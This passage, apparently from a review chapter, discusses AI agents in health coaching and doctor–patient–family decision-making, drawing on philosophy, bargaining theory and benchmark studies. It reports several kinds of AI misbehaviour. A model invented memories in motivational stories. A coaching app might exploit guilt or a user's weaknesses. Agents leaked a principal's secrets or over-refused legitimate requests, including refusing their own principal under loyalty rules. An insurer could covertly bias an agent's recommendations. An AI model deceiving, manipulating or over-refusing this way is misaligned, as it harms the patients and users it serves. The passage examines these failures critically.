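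Editing can also mislead the user. Vasileiou and colleagues designed OMOUAI so that a user's change always moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. This makes the system predictable, but it also lets a frightened patient weaken every argument for surgery until the verdict suits her. She is entitled to refuse surgery without doing this, but if she wants to know whether surgery would help her, the altered graph will mislead her. One remedy would be to let her change arguments about her values freely, but ask for a reason or source when she changes one about facts.

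Researchers still largely don't know whether any of this improves decisions. Dejl and colleagues report no study with users, and neither does the paper on OMOUAI. Vasileiou and colleagues, who propose agents that reason with people, ask whether correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, how easily people can find mistakes, and whether the system adds to their mental effort. Walton and colleagues cite one test from 2007, in which 220 graduate students in Naples used an argument-mapping tool to discuss the future of biofuels in Italy. The results suggested that such tools can improve complex deliberations, but the students were not patients, and no language model had drafted their arguments. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would plant an error, such as a misfiled scan, in a recommendation, then measure how often and how quickly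 patients and doctors catch it in an argument graph and in ordinary prose.

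## What if the conflict is within one person?

One person can have conflicting goals. A woman whose blood pressure is rising tells a coaching app on Sunday evening that she wants to walk for half an hour every day at seven. At seven on Tuesday, she is on the sofa and wants to stay there. The app can urge her to go out, as she planned on Sunday, or let her stay, as she wants to now. Either way, it favors one of her own wishes over the other.

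### A wish, a goal and a wish about wishes

Her wish to stay on the sofa may pass within an hour, but her wish to walk is a settled goal, because she has thought about it and will probably still have it next week. She may also have wishes about her wishes, such as wanting to be someone who likes walking.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used wishes of this last kind to explain what makes someone a person. These are the second-order desires that Emanuel and Emanuel had in mind when they criticised the informative doctor. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. He imagines two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug, he acts against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls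 a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

On this view, an agent should serve the desire that the person wants to win. For the woman on the sofa, that is probably her settled goal, but for other people it can be a passing wish. A man recovering from exhaustion, for example, may have run every day for years and wish he could stop driving himself so hard. If he feels like resting tonight, that is a wish he would like to have more often, so a coach that sends him out running doesn't help him. Umeå University's project *Digital Companions as Social Actors* focuses on companions for people like him, who have stress-related exhaustion.

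Frankfurt's critics asked why a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires, should have more authority than any other, since a person could question that one too. Second-order desires also often come from other people. A woman may wish she cared more about her weight only because her sister keeps mentioning it. So an agent should treat a second-order desire as good evidence of what someone would stand by, but not as an order. It seems reasonable for the agent to base its suggestions on the person's settled goals and to let the person decide in advance how hard it may push, though the final choice is still theirs.

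An agent can't easily tell a person's conflicting wishes apart. If she says "I don't feel like it," she may be in a bad mood, her goal may have changed or her knee may hurt.

### Why the Umeå agents start from activity theory

The Umeå group explains on its page *Interactive and Intelligent Systems* that a system must reason about motives, preferences and goals to support people in meaningful activities. The group's account of motives comes from activity theory, a school of psychology that goes back to Lev Vygotsky. The theory describes what people do at three levels. An activity, such as keeping healthy, has a motive that answers some need. People carry out the activity through actions, such as taking a walk before dinner, and each action has a conscious goal. Actions consist of operations, which people carry out without thinking.

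Many habits are operations. A man who takes the lift every morning without thinking about it hasn't weighed it against his goal of getting fitter. Ranking his goals won't change the habit. An agent first has to bring the habit to his attention and then connect it to something he cares about.

The right alternative depends on the person's motive, as it did for the two patients who wanted to stay out of a nursing home. An hour with a book may do just as well tonight if the woman walks to recover from work, but not if she walks for her blood pressure.

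Activity theorists expect motives to clash, and they think these clashes, which they call contradictions, help drive development. This helps explain why some of the group's agents disagree with people on purpose. But an agent can't use the theory to decide which motive should take priority.

An early Umeå design left the user to settle the conflict. In *A Semantic Model of Human-Agent Dialogues*, Baskar and Lindgren (2017) imagined an agent talking with Eva, an 84-year-old who has begun to walk around at night, about her sleep, pain and medicines. They define persuasion as changing a priority or a belief. When the agent makes a claim, it asks Eva whether she agrees, and if she doesn't, it treats its own argument as defeated. Eva doesn't have to give a counterargument, although the formal theory of argumentation would require one. This protects her from an agent that argues better than she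 does, but it also lets a passing mood defeat any argument. Baskar and Lindgren note that a defeated argument may still contain information that helps to solve the problem.

### A companion with permission to push

In *Argument-based human–AI collaboration for supporting behavior change to improve health* (2023), Kilic, Weck and colleagues asked what people would want from a digital companion that discusses their motives for and against a healthy action. They gave questionnaires to 40 and then 82 people in Scandinavia, aged 29 to 60, and tested a prototype with nine experts in fields such as nursing, nutrition and public health. Of the 122 people, 61% wanted an assistant that tracks things and reminds them, 57% a coach, 39% a health expert and 23% a companion more like a friend. More than half chose a combination of these roles. In the second questionnaire, about half wanted the agent to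 challenge them to some extent.

In the first questionnaire, these preferences seemed to depend on how ready someone is to change. The second showed no clear pattern, so Kilic and colleagues decided to rely on what each user asks for. The experts disagreed as well. Most liked a warm but challenging character. The next favourite was unfriendly and challenging, which some found fun and "a little evil" and others "terrible".

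The worked example is Jane, who is based on one of the participants. She wants to exercise more, lose weight and reduce stress, and she plans to walk her dog for 30 minutes. She often lacks energy and time, and the weather is usually bad. The agent ranks four options: the full walk, a 15-minute walk, letting the dog into the backyard over lunch, and doing nothing. It excludes doing nothing because the dog needs care. It then suggests the full walk and moves down the list as Jane objects.

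The agent can answer Jane's objections with two argument templates that Kilic and colleagues added to the usual ones. In an argument "from position to support", it accepts that she has good reasons to skip the activity this time. In an argument "from position to create tension", it pushes back. For example, if she mentions the rain, it tells her that people aren't made of sugar. Even when the agent calculates that pushing back would work best, it may do so only if she has said she wants to be challenged.

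This is close to Frankfurt's idea in practice, because when Jane asks for a push, she is saying which of her wishes she wants to act on. But she gives permission when she sets up the app, before she knows what kind of evening she will have. She can partly deal with this by changing the subject to how the agent is treating her. Kilic and colleagues also acknowledge that creating tension may make some people more anxious and stressed, which would be a poor result for someone who walks partly to reduce stress.

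Designers should give the percentages little weight, because people chose roles before seeing any dialogues. The experts, who used the prototype, liked the warm characters more than one would expect from the survey.

### A calendar that argues back

In *Developing teamwork* (2024), Kaelin, Tewari and colleagues built an agent that provokes conflict. Eight people aged 20 to 71 planned their coming week on a tablet, taking turns with the agent to add activities to a calendar. The design follows the psychologist Bruce Tuckman, who argued in 1965 that groups get to know each other (forming), clash (storming) and come to accept each other's ways (norming) before they perform well.

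The program moved between stages by counting replies. If a person refused two of the agent's suggestions, the conflict stage began. If the person kept accepting them, the agent started the conflict after the fourth suggestion. It then deleted activities the person added, gave a reason, and proposed ones the person had already rejected. It stopped when the person had accepted two of its proposals or refused two. After two refusals, the agent pointed out that they kept disagreeing and asked why.

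Participants opened the conflict stage in seven of the eight cases, and the agent opened the settling stage in five. These counts are less informative than they sound because the program took everyone through all three stages. Participants opened the conflict stage simply by turning down two suggestions, and the agent opened the settling stage in the five cases where the person kept refusing. In interviews afterwards, only three people described any settling. The others remained frustrated, and one gave up on the agent and planned the rest himself.

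All three people who noticed an improvement were among the five whom the agent had asked about the disagreement. Kaelin and colleagues suggest that bringing the conflict into the open may have helped. That is plausible, but even if the question made no difference, there was about an 18% chance that all three would come from those five (10 of the 56 possible groups of three). Seven out of eight is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, and that range doesn't account for the researchers having recruited whoever was available.

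The task took between 8 and 23 minutes, so it couldn't show whether anyone's week became healthier. A study of this size can still uncover reactions that designers hadn't expected and suggest reasons for them. Several participants were upset when the agent deleted activities that mattered to them, yet some also thought that an agent that always agreed would be of little use. These views are compatible, because an agent can object without deleting anything. One participant suggested that it could warn her when her evening plans would leave her too little sleep before an early start.

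### Invented memories and misread refusals

Language models make it easier to put someone's motives into words, though they may also invent motives and events. Baskar, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Towards collaborative planning for health promotion through person-tailored storytelling and argumentation*, used GPT-4 to turn a log of a person's activities into short motivational stories. Their test character, Lars, is 70. He rates forest walks 5 out of 5 for both fun and importance, and daily exercise 1 for both. In one prompt, they asked GPT-4, as his coach, to convince him of the activities that would make next week happy. GPT-4 wrote a plain story and a more creative one for each of five prompts.

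Two occupational therapy researchers judged the stories. The model had invented a pet named Max, put events in the wrong season and added social occasions that were not in the log. The creative versions were more engaging but more likely to contain such inventions. Baskar and colleagues deliberately allowed some inventions to see how people would respond, and they plan to add checks and involve older adults. The inventions would matter a good deal in real use, because a story that persuades Lars to go out by describing a happy walk that never took place deceives him, even if going out is good for him.

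An agent can also misunderstand a refusal. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025), a design paper, gives the example of a user who turns down a run because it is raining. The agent may not have known that it was raining, that the user prefers not to run in the rain, or that the user never runs in the rain.

The agent uses default logic, in which a rule holds unless something contradicts it. To find the mistake, the agent states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its advice, and the user picks out what is wrong. If the agent had treated that item as certain, it shows the facts that led to it, and the user removes the false ones. If the agent had only assumed the item, it asks what the user would prefer. Depending on the answer, it changes the order of preferences, adds a new rule or corrects the conditions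 of an existing one.

Wolff and colleagues had not yet tested the dialogue with users, and they left for later the problem of distinguishing a permanent change from a temporary exception. The agent faces this problem with the woman on the sofa. If it treats her refusal on Tuesday as permanent, it will stop suggesting walks that she still wants to take, but if it treats every refusal as an exception, it will never detect that she has lost interest in walking.

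### Do coaches change what people do?

*Participatory design and evaluation of digital coaching for improving health* (2025) followed five ordinary users and three nurses through their first four weeks with StarCoach, an app from Umeå that covers several health habits at once. The study looked partly at how people managed conflicting goals with the coach's help. All five ordinary users reported more healthy activities, but they were volunteers reporting on themselves, and there was no comparison group. Four weeks is also early, since on average about half the participants in studies of digital programmes drop out.

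Randomised trials can answer the question better. Meyer and Elsweiler (2025), in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, ran one with MIcha, a chatbot based on GPT-4. It uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change without pressing them to change. According to Kilian's (2025) summary in *Article in the International Journal of Human Computer Studies*, even short conversations made people readier to change, and the method reduced potential harms in the chatbot's output. How well a conversation went also depended on the type of user, such as how reflective or cooperative they were.

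Readiness to change is useful, but people who are ready may still not change. Kilian reports no effect on what people went on to do and no size for the effect on readiness. In the second questionnaire by Kilic and colleagues, 75% of people were already considering a change in their physical activity within three months. Many of them, like the woman on the sofa, probably needed help on a particular evening more than another reason to exercise.

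A useful trial would compare the same app with and without a language model for at least several months and measure activity with a step counter instead of asking about it. Kilic and colleagues planned a six-month randomised trial of their own companion, followed by six more months of continued use. Asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the pressure would also help, because a coach could fail the man recovering from exhaustion even if it raised his step count.

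### Support and manipulation

A coach that works has some power over the person who uses it. It can use that power in quite different ways to get the woman off the sofa:

| What the agent does | Example | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | It tells her that regular walking tends to lower blood pressure. | She can judge whether this is true and whether it matters tonight. |
| Reminds | At seven, it shows her the plan she made on Sunday. | She may have forgotten the plan. |
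| Nudges | It makes the button for starting a walk large and the one for skipping it small. | One choice takes less effort, though both remain open. |
| Exploits a weakness | It waits until she is lonely and tells her that she lets everyone down. | She is in no state to judge the claim. |

One test is whether the method would still work if she knew exactly what the agent was doing and why. Reasons and reminders usually pass. A nudge may pass too, since a large button is convenient even if she knows why it is large. Guilt about the lonely evening probably fails, although guilt sometimes works on people who see through it. Because of that exception, it helps to also ask whether she would have agreed to the method beforehand, in a calm moment.

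Jane's dog is a harder case. Her companion app records whom she plans to walk with, partly because this shows who might be disappointed if she stays in. The app's message that the dog will miss its walk is true and appeals to a duty Jane herself named as a motive, but it also makes her feel guilty. The message seems fair as long as it is true and she can turn it off. It would be manipulative if the app had learned that guilt works best on her when she is low and saved the message for those evenings. Nobody could tell the difference by reading the message, so anyone who checks such a system also has to look at how it chooses its messages.

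Kilic and colleagues suggest that a system could combine formal argument with nudging, which they describe as presenting information to maximise its intended impact. That aim is risky for a coaching program. If the program tries out messages and keeps whichever ones get a user off the sofa, it may find the user's weaknesses even though nobody designed it to.

Pressure is sometimes appropriate. Kilic and colleagues cite an interview study of ten nurses in northern Sweden, which found that patient-centred conversations are preferable but that someone unwilling to change may need to be pressured and challenged. Those nurses see people at health checks at ages 40, 50 and 60 and can watch how they react, whereas an app can apply pressure every evening and may not detect that it is doing harm.

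### Should an agent hold people to their plans?

People often change their minds simply because a temptation has come closer. Psychologists describe this with a formula in which

present value = size of the reward / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1 per day, that an evening on the sofa is worth 30, and that a walk is worth 50 but she feels the benefit a day later. On Sunday evening, two days ahead, the sofa is worth 30/3 = 10 to her and the walk 50/4 = 12.5, so she plans to walk. At seven on Tuesday evening the sofa is worth 30 and the walk 50/2 = 25, so she stays in. The two are level at seven that morning. If she discounted the future at a constant rate, as a bank does with interest, her preference would never switch.

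This is the best case for holding her to the plan. She has learned nothing since Sunday, and if the agent asked her on Wednesday about Friday, she would choose the walk again. Someone who gives in every time the sofa is near can't carry out any plan whose benefits come slowly. She may have asked for help because she knows this about herself. If so, an agent that gives way at once isn't doing what she asked.

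One objection is that the formula leaves out what she may have learned by Tuesday evening, such as that her knee is swollen or that a friend needs to talk. It was also easier to be ambitious on Sunday, when the effort was two days away. And sometimes her values have changed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He signs a document giving it away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her to later. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel bound to the young man, but the older man could object that a person he no longer agrees with is controlling his life. In a more ordinary case, a woman who stops her evening walks to sit with her dying father hasn't given in to temptation, and an app that holds her to the plan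 is enforcing a goal that matters less to her than being with him.

An agent can allow for both cases by holding her to the plan only lightly and for a limited time. Before it cancels a walk, it could ask one question, such as whether something has come up. If she wants a stronger commitment, such as a deposit she loses when she stays in, she should choose it herself, and it should have an end date and an exception for illness. The agent should also ask her about the plan itself when she isn't about to choose between the sofa and the walk, such as on a weekend morning.

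But what she does in the evenings is evidence too. If she has skipped four Tuesdays in a row, she may not be able to live with the goal she set. Instead of pushing her harder on the fifth, the agent could ask whether ten minutes at lunchtime would suit her better.

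## What should an agent do when patient, clinician and family want different things?

*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old, Alex, who has chronic kidney disease. He feels well, but his blood pressure is high, and his clinicians recommend a strict low-salt diet, a daily medicine and regular check-ups. Alex and his parent agree without raising concerns. At school, he finds it tedious to read labels and lonely to turn down the food his friends share. His parent asks a general-purpose chatbot for low-salt meals, but its suggestions don't suit the family's usual food, their budget or the school day. Alex starts eating chips after sports practice, the family plays down these lapses, and by the next visit he has followed the diet only some of the time.

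A children's kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the story was realistic. The clinician wanted to lower the long-term risk to Alex's kidneys, the parent wanted him to follow the plan and stay safe, and Alex wanted a normal life and some independence. Nobody mentioned these priorities at the first visit. The chatbot served only the parent, and the clinician never saw its advice.

Chung and colleagues propose an agent that works with the patient, clinician and family. Before a visit, it would help Alex log his meals, look for patterns in his salt intake and ask him when the diet is hardest to follow. It would then summarize his medical readings and difficulties together. During the visit, it could show how his blood pressure might change depending on how closely he followed the diet. The clinician would still have the authority to decide, while Alex would control his own part in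 the plan.

This is a design argument, and the paper reports no trial. Chung and colleagues ask whether such an agent would ease tensions between people or make them worse, and how much independence people would want it to have. Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, put a similar question to 27 women, using a fictional pregnancy in which software could supply predictions, recommend an option or decide by itself. Preferences varied with the person and the situation.

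The proposal has two weak points. Alex may stop logging the chips if he knows his parent will read about them in the summary everyone sees. And a shared understanding may not end the conflict, because Alex could accept the forecast and still care more about lunch with his friends. Somebody would then have to give way, unless the agent could find a new plan that suited everyone. For example, Alex might cut more salt at breakfast and dinner so that he could eat more freely at lunch, provided the clinician considered the total safe.

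### What happens if they fail to agree?

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two parties who could both gain from an agreement. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if the talks failed. Among the options that leave neither party worse off than that, the rule picks the one with the largest value of

(patient's total − patient's disagreement value) × (doctor's total − doctor's disagreement value).

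Multiplying the gains favours balanced results, since gains of 50 and 50 give 2,500 while gains of 90 and 10 give 900. The rule also works even if a point isn't worth the same to the patient as to the doctor, because doubling all the patient's numbers would double every product and the same option would win.

The table applies the rule to the weighted totals from the invented case.

| | Patient's total | Doctor's total | Product if failure is worth 0 to both | Patient's gain over waiting | Doctor's gain over waiting |
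|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment | 39 | 65 | 2,535 | −35 | 19 |
| Moderate treatment | 62.5 | 61.5 | 3,844 | −11.5 | 15.5 |
| Watchful waiting | 74 | 46 | 3,404 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate treatment wins if failing to agree is worth zero to both sides. But a total of zero means the worst score on every goal, and a failed consultation rarely leaves a patient that badly off. She more likely goes home without treatment, which is close to watchful waiting. Any option other than waiting would then leave her worse off than not agreeing, so no bargain exists.

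Now suppose that the hospital has already started intensive treatment and will continue unless both sides agree to change it. The doctor loses by any move away from it, so again there is no bargain, and this time the patient gets the option she likes least. The totals are the same in both situations, but the outcome depends on whether she can refuse treatment, not on Nash's formula. The law of consent generally gives the right to refuse to a patient who is able to decide.

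If failing to agree is worth nothing to the doctor, moderate treatment wins when it is worth less than about 28 points to the patient, and waiting wins when it is worth more. So a patient who can see another doctor gets her first choice, while one who has nowhere else to go gets the compromise. In medicine, this favours the patients who need the least help, though it may be acceptable when two companies bargain over a price. Voting would be no better, since the doctor and a son could outvote the patient on her own treatment.

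Bargaining makes more sense when each party can refuse something. If the patient's plan to stay at home depends on her daughter getting up every night, the daughter may refuse, and the two have to find terms both can accept. Alex has a similar power in practice, since he decides what he eats at lunch even if his clinician and parent agree on a diet without him.

### Software that bargains for doctor and patient

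*Fuzzy constraint-based agent negotiation framework for doctor-patient shared decision-making* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses one agent to bargain for the doctor and another for the patient, partly because doctors have little time to negotiate in person. Each agent has a weight for every issue and a range of values for that issue that would fully satisfy it. Its satisfaction falls gradually outside that range, which is why the constraints are called "fuzzy". The agents take turns making offers. Each begins by demanding full satisfaction, then lowers its demand according to how far the other side has moved, how satisfactory its own last offer was and how much time has passed. It accepts the first offer that meets its current demand.

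In the worked example, the patient is an eight-year-old with asthma. The doctor's agent opens by proposing a treatment that costs 4,000 yuan and scores 7 out of 10 for effectiveness, and the patient's agent opens by proposing one that costs 1,000 yuan and scores 9. In the seventh round they agree on a treatment that costs 3,790 yuan, with an effectiveness of 9 and 7% each for side effects and risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction with this agreement is 0.77 for the patient's agent and 0.53 for the doctor's.

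The doctor's score is low because the doctor's agent is fully satisfied with an effectiveness of 7 to 8 and side effects of 10% to 15% and, oddly, less satisfied with anything better. It therefore treats a more effective medicine with fewer side effects as a concession.

A second program then ranks real treatments by how closely they resemble the agreement, so a treatment can rank lower for being better than what the agents agreed on. The program ranked a combination inhaler plus the drug theophylline first and the inhaler alone third. By the paper's figures, the inhaler alone costs less, is more convenient and has far fewer side effects, though it is slightly less effective and may be slightly riskier.

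Lin and colleagues set both sides' reservation value, the lowest satisfaction they would accept, at zero. This resembles the assumption that favored moderate treatment in the invented case. The preferences came from questionnaires at a hospital in Xiamen, but software agents did all the bargaining. With five issues, the two agents' combined satisfaction was about 1.31 out of 2, against 1.29 for a method that concedes according to the time left. Negotiations over nine issues took less than four seconds on average. Lin and colleagues write that doctor and patient approved the asthma recommendation, but they leave tests in clinical practice to future work.

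A year later, *An opponent model for agent-based shared decision-making via a genetic algorithm* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2023) added a way to predict the other side's preferences. The program starts with 100 random guesses about the other side's weights and satisfactory ranges. It favours guesses under which the other side would have liked its own offers, combines the best ones, makes some random changes and repeats this up to 50 times. It also assumes that a party who gives way a lot on an issue cares little about it. In another simulation, based on the same questionnaire and some generated data, agents using these predictions came within about 0.1 of the joint satisfaction they reached when they knew each other's preferences.

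Predicting hidden preferences suits a consultation less well than a market, where buyers have good reason to conceal the most they would pay. A patient may give way on cost because she is in awe of the doctor, and the program would infer that money doesn't matter to her. Charles and colleagues made sharing information a condition of shared decision-making, so if her preferences are unclear, the obvious remedy is to ask her. The 2022 system also keeps preferences fixed during bargaining, although many patients need the conversation to form theirs.

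Petukhova, Sharifullaeva and Klakow (2019), in *Modelling Shared Decision Making in Medical Negotiations*, tested their agents on people who were not doctors or patients. The agents play patients with type 2 diabetes so that trainees can practise negotiating. The two sides have to agree on medicine, diet, activity and exercise, and each has private ratings of the options from −4 to 4. Ten people negotiated with each other and five others negotiated with the agents. None of the fifteen knew the subject.

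Of the three kinds of agent, one matches how cooperative the trainee is, one accepts losses on some issues in return for gains on others, and one rejects every option it dislikes.

| | Two people | Person and mirroring agent | Person and trading agent | Person and rejecting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached agreement | 78.0% | 95.6% | 87.0% | 76.2% |
| Agreements that were Pareto efficient | 82.4% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 76.0% |
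| Deals with a negative total for a party | 21.0% | 47.8% | 21.7% | 33.3% |

The paper says at one point that people agreed less often with agents than with each other, but its detailed results show the opposite for two of the three agents. Trainees nearly always reached agreement with the mirroring agent, and almost every agreement was Pareto efficient, meaning neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. Yet almost half of these agreements were bad for somebody. An agreement in which the patient gives in on everything is also Pareto efficient, so designers shouldn't judge a mediating agent by how often people agree.

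### Is the doctor's preference an interest or evidence?

These systems all treat the doctor as a party whose preferences should be satisfied to some degree. But Lin and colleagues (2023) say the doctor's preference comes from medical expertise and experience, which makes it sound more like advice. Petukhova and colleagues note that models of medical negotiation often represent the patient's best interest by the doctor's view of it.

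The difference affects how an agent should use the doctor's numbers. Suppose the doctor in the invented case has seen many similar patients lose their independence sooner than they expected. If this persuades the patient to lower her independence score for watchful waiting from 80 to 55, her total for waiting drops from 74 to 61.5, and moderate treatment, at 62.5, becomes her own first choice. Her scores now reflect the doctor's experience, so also giving the doctor a share in a bargain would count that experience twice.

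A doctor can also offer evidence about weights, and might report that patients who dreaded a treatment's burden often minded it less after the first month. The patient can take that into account or decide that she is different. The doctor may even argue, as Emanuel and Emanuel would allow, that she should care more about living longer. The agent should change her weights only if she is persuaded.

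This can give too much power to patients who are frightened or misinformed. Explaining the options and asking them again addresses that problem better than giving the doctor a fixed share of the decision, which would also override patients who understand their options.

Doctors have their own interests, including conscience, workload, legal risk and sometimes pay. In the asthma example, the doctor's agent is fully satisfied only if the treatment costs at least 4,000 yuan. The doctor may believe that cheaper treatments work less well, or the hospital may need the income, and nobody can tell which from the number. So an agent that collects a doctor's preferences should also collect the reasons. The patient can question the belief that cheaper treatments work less well, an objection of conscience may limit what that doctor offers, and the hospital's income shouldn't affect the recommendation.

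Relatives often have interests of their own as well as evidence about the patient. A daughter may know that her mother has always hated hospitals, which is evidence about her mother's preferences. The daughter's need for sleep is a separate interest, which she is entitled to raise on her own behalf.

### One assistant, several principals

A principal is a person or organization that an agent acts for. Developers mostly train language models to serve one principal at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 26 models handle several principals at once in three office tasks.

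In the first task, people of different rank give instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might halt a project that an engineer wants to continue, and the model has to choose the valid instructions and carry them out. In the second, it guards information such as salaries from people who may lie about their authority, while answering those who are entitled to know. In the third, it schedules a meeting among people who may reveal their availability only bit by bit. These are the scores of four of the stronger models, out of 100:

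| | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Answering entitled users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GLM-5.3 had the best average of the 26 models but failed to schedule a valid meeting in a fifth of cases. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it often failed to give an answer to people who had a right to one. Claude-Sonnet-5 protected information less well as conversations grew longer, with its score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

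Scheduling is the task most like Alex's case, because the agent has to find out what each person can accept before it proposes anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when people disclosed their full availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. People probably disclose even less when the subject is their health or their family.

The benchmark's rules of authority are much simpler than a hospital's. Every simulated user has a level from 1 to 10, and the user with the higher level wins. No single ranking would work in a hospital, where the surgeon decides how to close a wound but the patient decides whether to have the operation. Yang and colleagues don't recommend a fixed ranking for real use and would base authority on things such as ownership, delegation and consent. They also set in advance how much each person's wishes count. The scores therefore measure how well models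 follow rules about authority, not how well they would weigh one person's goals against another's.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied an agent that represents one principal in dealings with others. In one example, the agent is selling a used car and must not reveal that the owner would accept $12,000. It can fail by naming the figure or hinting that the owner is in a hurry, including in an advert, or by giving in to an ultimatum. It can also fail by refusing the owner's reasonable requests. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, contains 75 items of this kind, and they compared 13 models on 36 of them under three sets of instructions.

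The rate of harmful failures ranged from 5.5% for Gemini-2.5-flash to 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The lowest figure is doubtful, since the same model scored between 14% and 19% in one set of runs. Nine models averaged below 20%, while GPT-5 reached 71.1%. The three worst models failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations, and they leaked something in only 3%. The nine best refused a legitimate request in 14% of conversations and leaked something in 12%.

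Li and Shi also wrote a set of loyalty rules for models, including an instruction to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims the model couldn't verify. The rules helped some models but made those that already refused most refuse even more. In a separate test of 12 items, the rules led the agent to refuse its own principal's requests nine times. Labelling each message to show whom the agent was talking to reduced this to three.

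Li and Shi argue that there is a trade-off between leaking and refusing, and that none of their methods avoids it. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since GLM-5.3 beat Claude-Sonnet-5 both at protecting information and at answering users who were entitled to it. However, the two studies used different tasks, and in both, language models played the other people. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

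An agent that disputes a bill with an insurer needs this kind of loyalty, but it could be dangerous in a consultation, where an agent that distrusted the doctor might conceal that the patient had stopped taking her tablets. Alex's agent needs something in between. The family and the clinician could agree at the start that the clinician sees his salt intake, that his parent sees only whether the week went roughly to plan, and that nobody sees where he ate or with whom. They should also tell Alex, before he logs anything, which dangerous readings the agent would report to everyone. Yang and colleagues recommend access checks outside the model, which seems wise if a model may stop following such an agreement by the tenth message.

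### When someone else answers for the patient

In the asthma example, the patient's largest weight is 0.3, for cost. Few eight-year-olds have a view on whether treatment should cost 1,000 or 3,500 yuan, so a parent probably supplied that weight. A family's budget is a legitimate concern, but an agent that records it as the child's preference hides a possible conflict between child and parent. The child may care most about playing football or not having to use an inhaler in front of classmates, and the agent could ask the child about that directly.

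Parents normally decide for a young child, within limits that protect the child's welfare, and the child's own view counts for more as the child gets older. Chung and colleagues point out that young patients differ in how ready they are to take responsibility for their care. An agent for Alex should therefore expect his role to grow and shouldn't keep the settings his parent chose when he was 12.

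An adult may lose capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a particular decision. The relative who then speaks for her is meant to report her weights, but surrogates often report their own wishes instead. In the invented case, suppose the daughter shares the doctor's weights and, without noticing, gives answers halfway between her mother's weights and her own. The best option then changes from watchful waiting to moderate treatment. An agent could ask the daughter separately what her mother would choose and what she herself hopes for. Being able to state her own hopes might help her keep them out of her answer about her mother.

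A patient who has lost capacity has also lost the power to refuse, which protected her in the bargaining example. If her relatives and doctors can't agree, her current treatment may continue by default. But she may still be able to take part in the decision. For example, a woman with dementia who can't compare survival figures may be clear that she wants to sleep in her own bed.

A patient's present wishes may conflict with her earlier ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy. Suppose she had signed a document years before, refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin thinks her carers should follow it, because it expresses her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo now has different interests and may no longer care about the ones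 the document protects. An agent that calculates totals from stored weights favors the earlier wishes, as Dworkin does, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

### The hospital and the insurer

A hospital or insurer seldom joins the discussion, but it can influence the choice by removing an option, adding a weight for cost or deciding what happens if nobody agrees. Even a small weight for cost can change the recommendation. Suppose a new patient shares the doctor's weights, so intensive treatment is best for him with a total of 65, against 61.5 for moderate treatment. His insurer then adds cost as a fourth goal, on which intensive treatment scores 0, moderate treatment 50 and watchful waiting 100. If cost gets a weight of 0.1 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the totals become 58.5 for intensive treatment, 60.4 for moderate treatment and 51.4 for watchful waiting,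 so the agent now recommends moderate treatment. Any weight above about 0.065 puts moderate treatment ahead of intensive treatment. If the agent is a language model, the insurer might need to add only a sentence to its instructions to get the same result.

Hospitals have good reason to think beyond one patient, since an intensive care bed can't serve two people at once. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) simulated this kind of conflict by having two language-model agents negotiate over intensive care beds, ventilators and other resources for groups of eight invented patients. One agent followed an ethical theory, while the other either had no such guidance or was biased toward certain demographic groups. After three rounds, their joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone, but the first agent only partly corrected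 the other's bias.

Chaki and colleagues relate these limits to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person always gets their way. This is a serious problem when a hospital divides beds among patients. It matters less when one patient chooses among available treatments, because we usually want one person's ranking to prevail in that case.

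A shortage of beds or money should limit which options are available, under rules the hospital or insurer publishes and applies to every patient. The agent shouldn't secretly factor the shortage into its ranking of a patient's options. A patient who learns that his insurer won't pay for intensive treatment can appeal, pay for it himself or look for another hospital. He is unlikely to try any of these if the agent tells him only that moderate treatment suits him best.

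## How can an agent act well while unsure of a person's goal?

Even an agent that serves only the patient has to start helping before it knows what she wants. It may need to book an appointment or draft a plan after seeing only a few of her choices. Researchers first studied an easier problem, in which everyone already knows the goal and only has to pursue it together.

### When do two parties act together?

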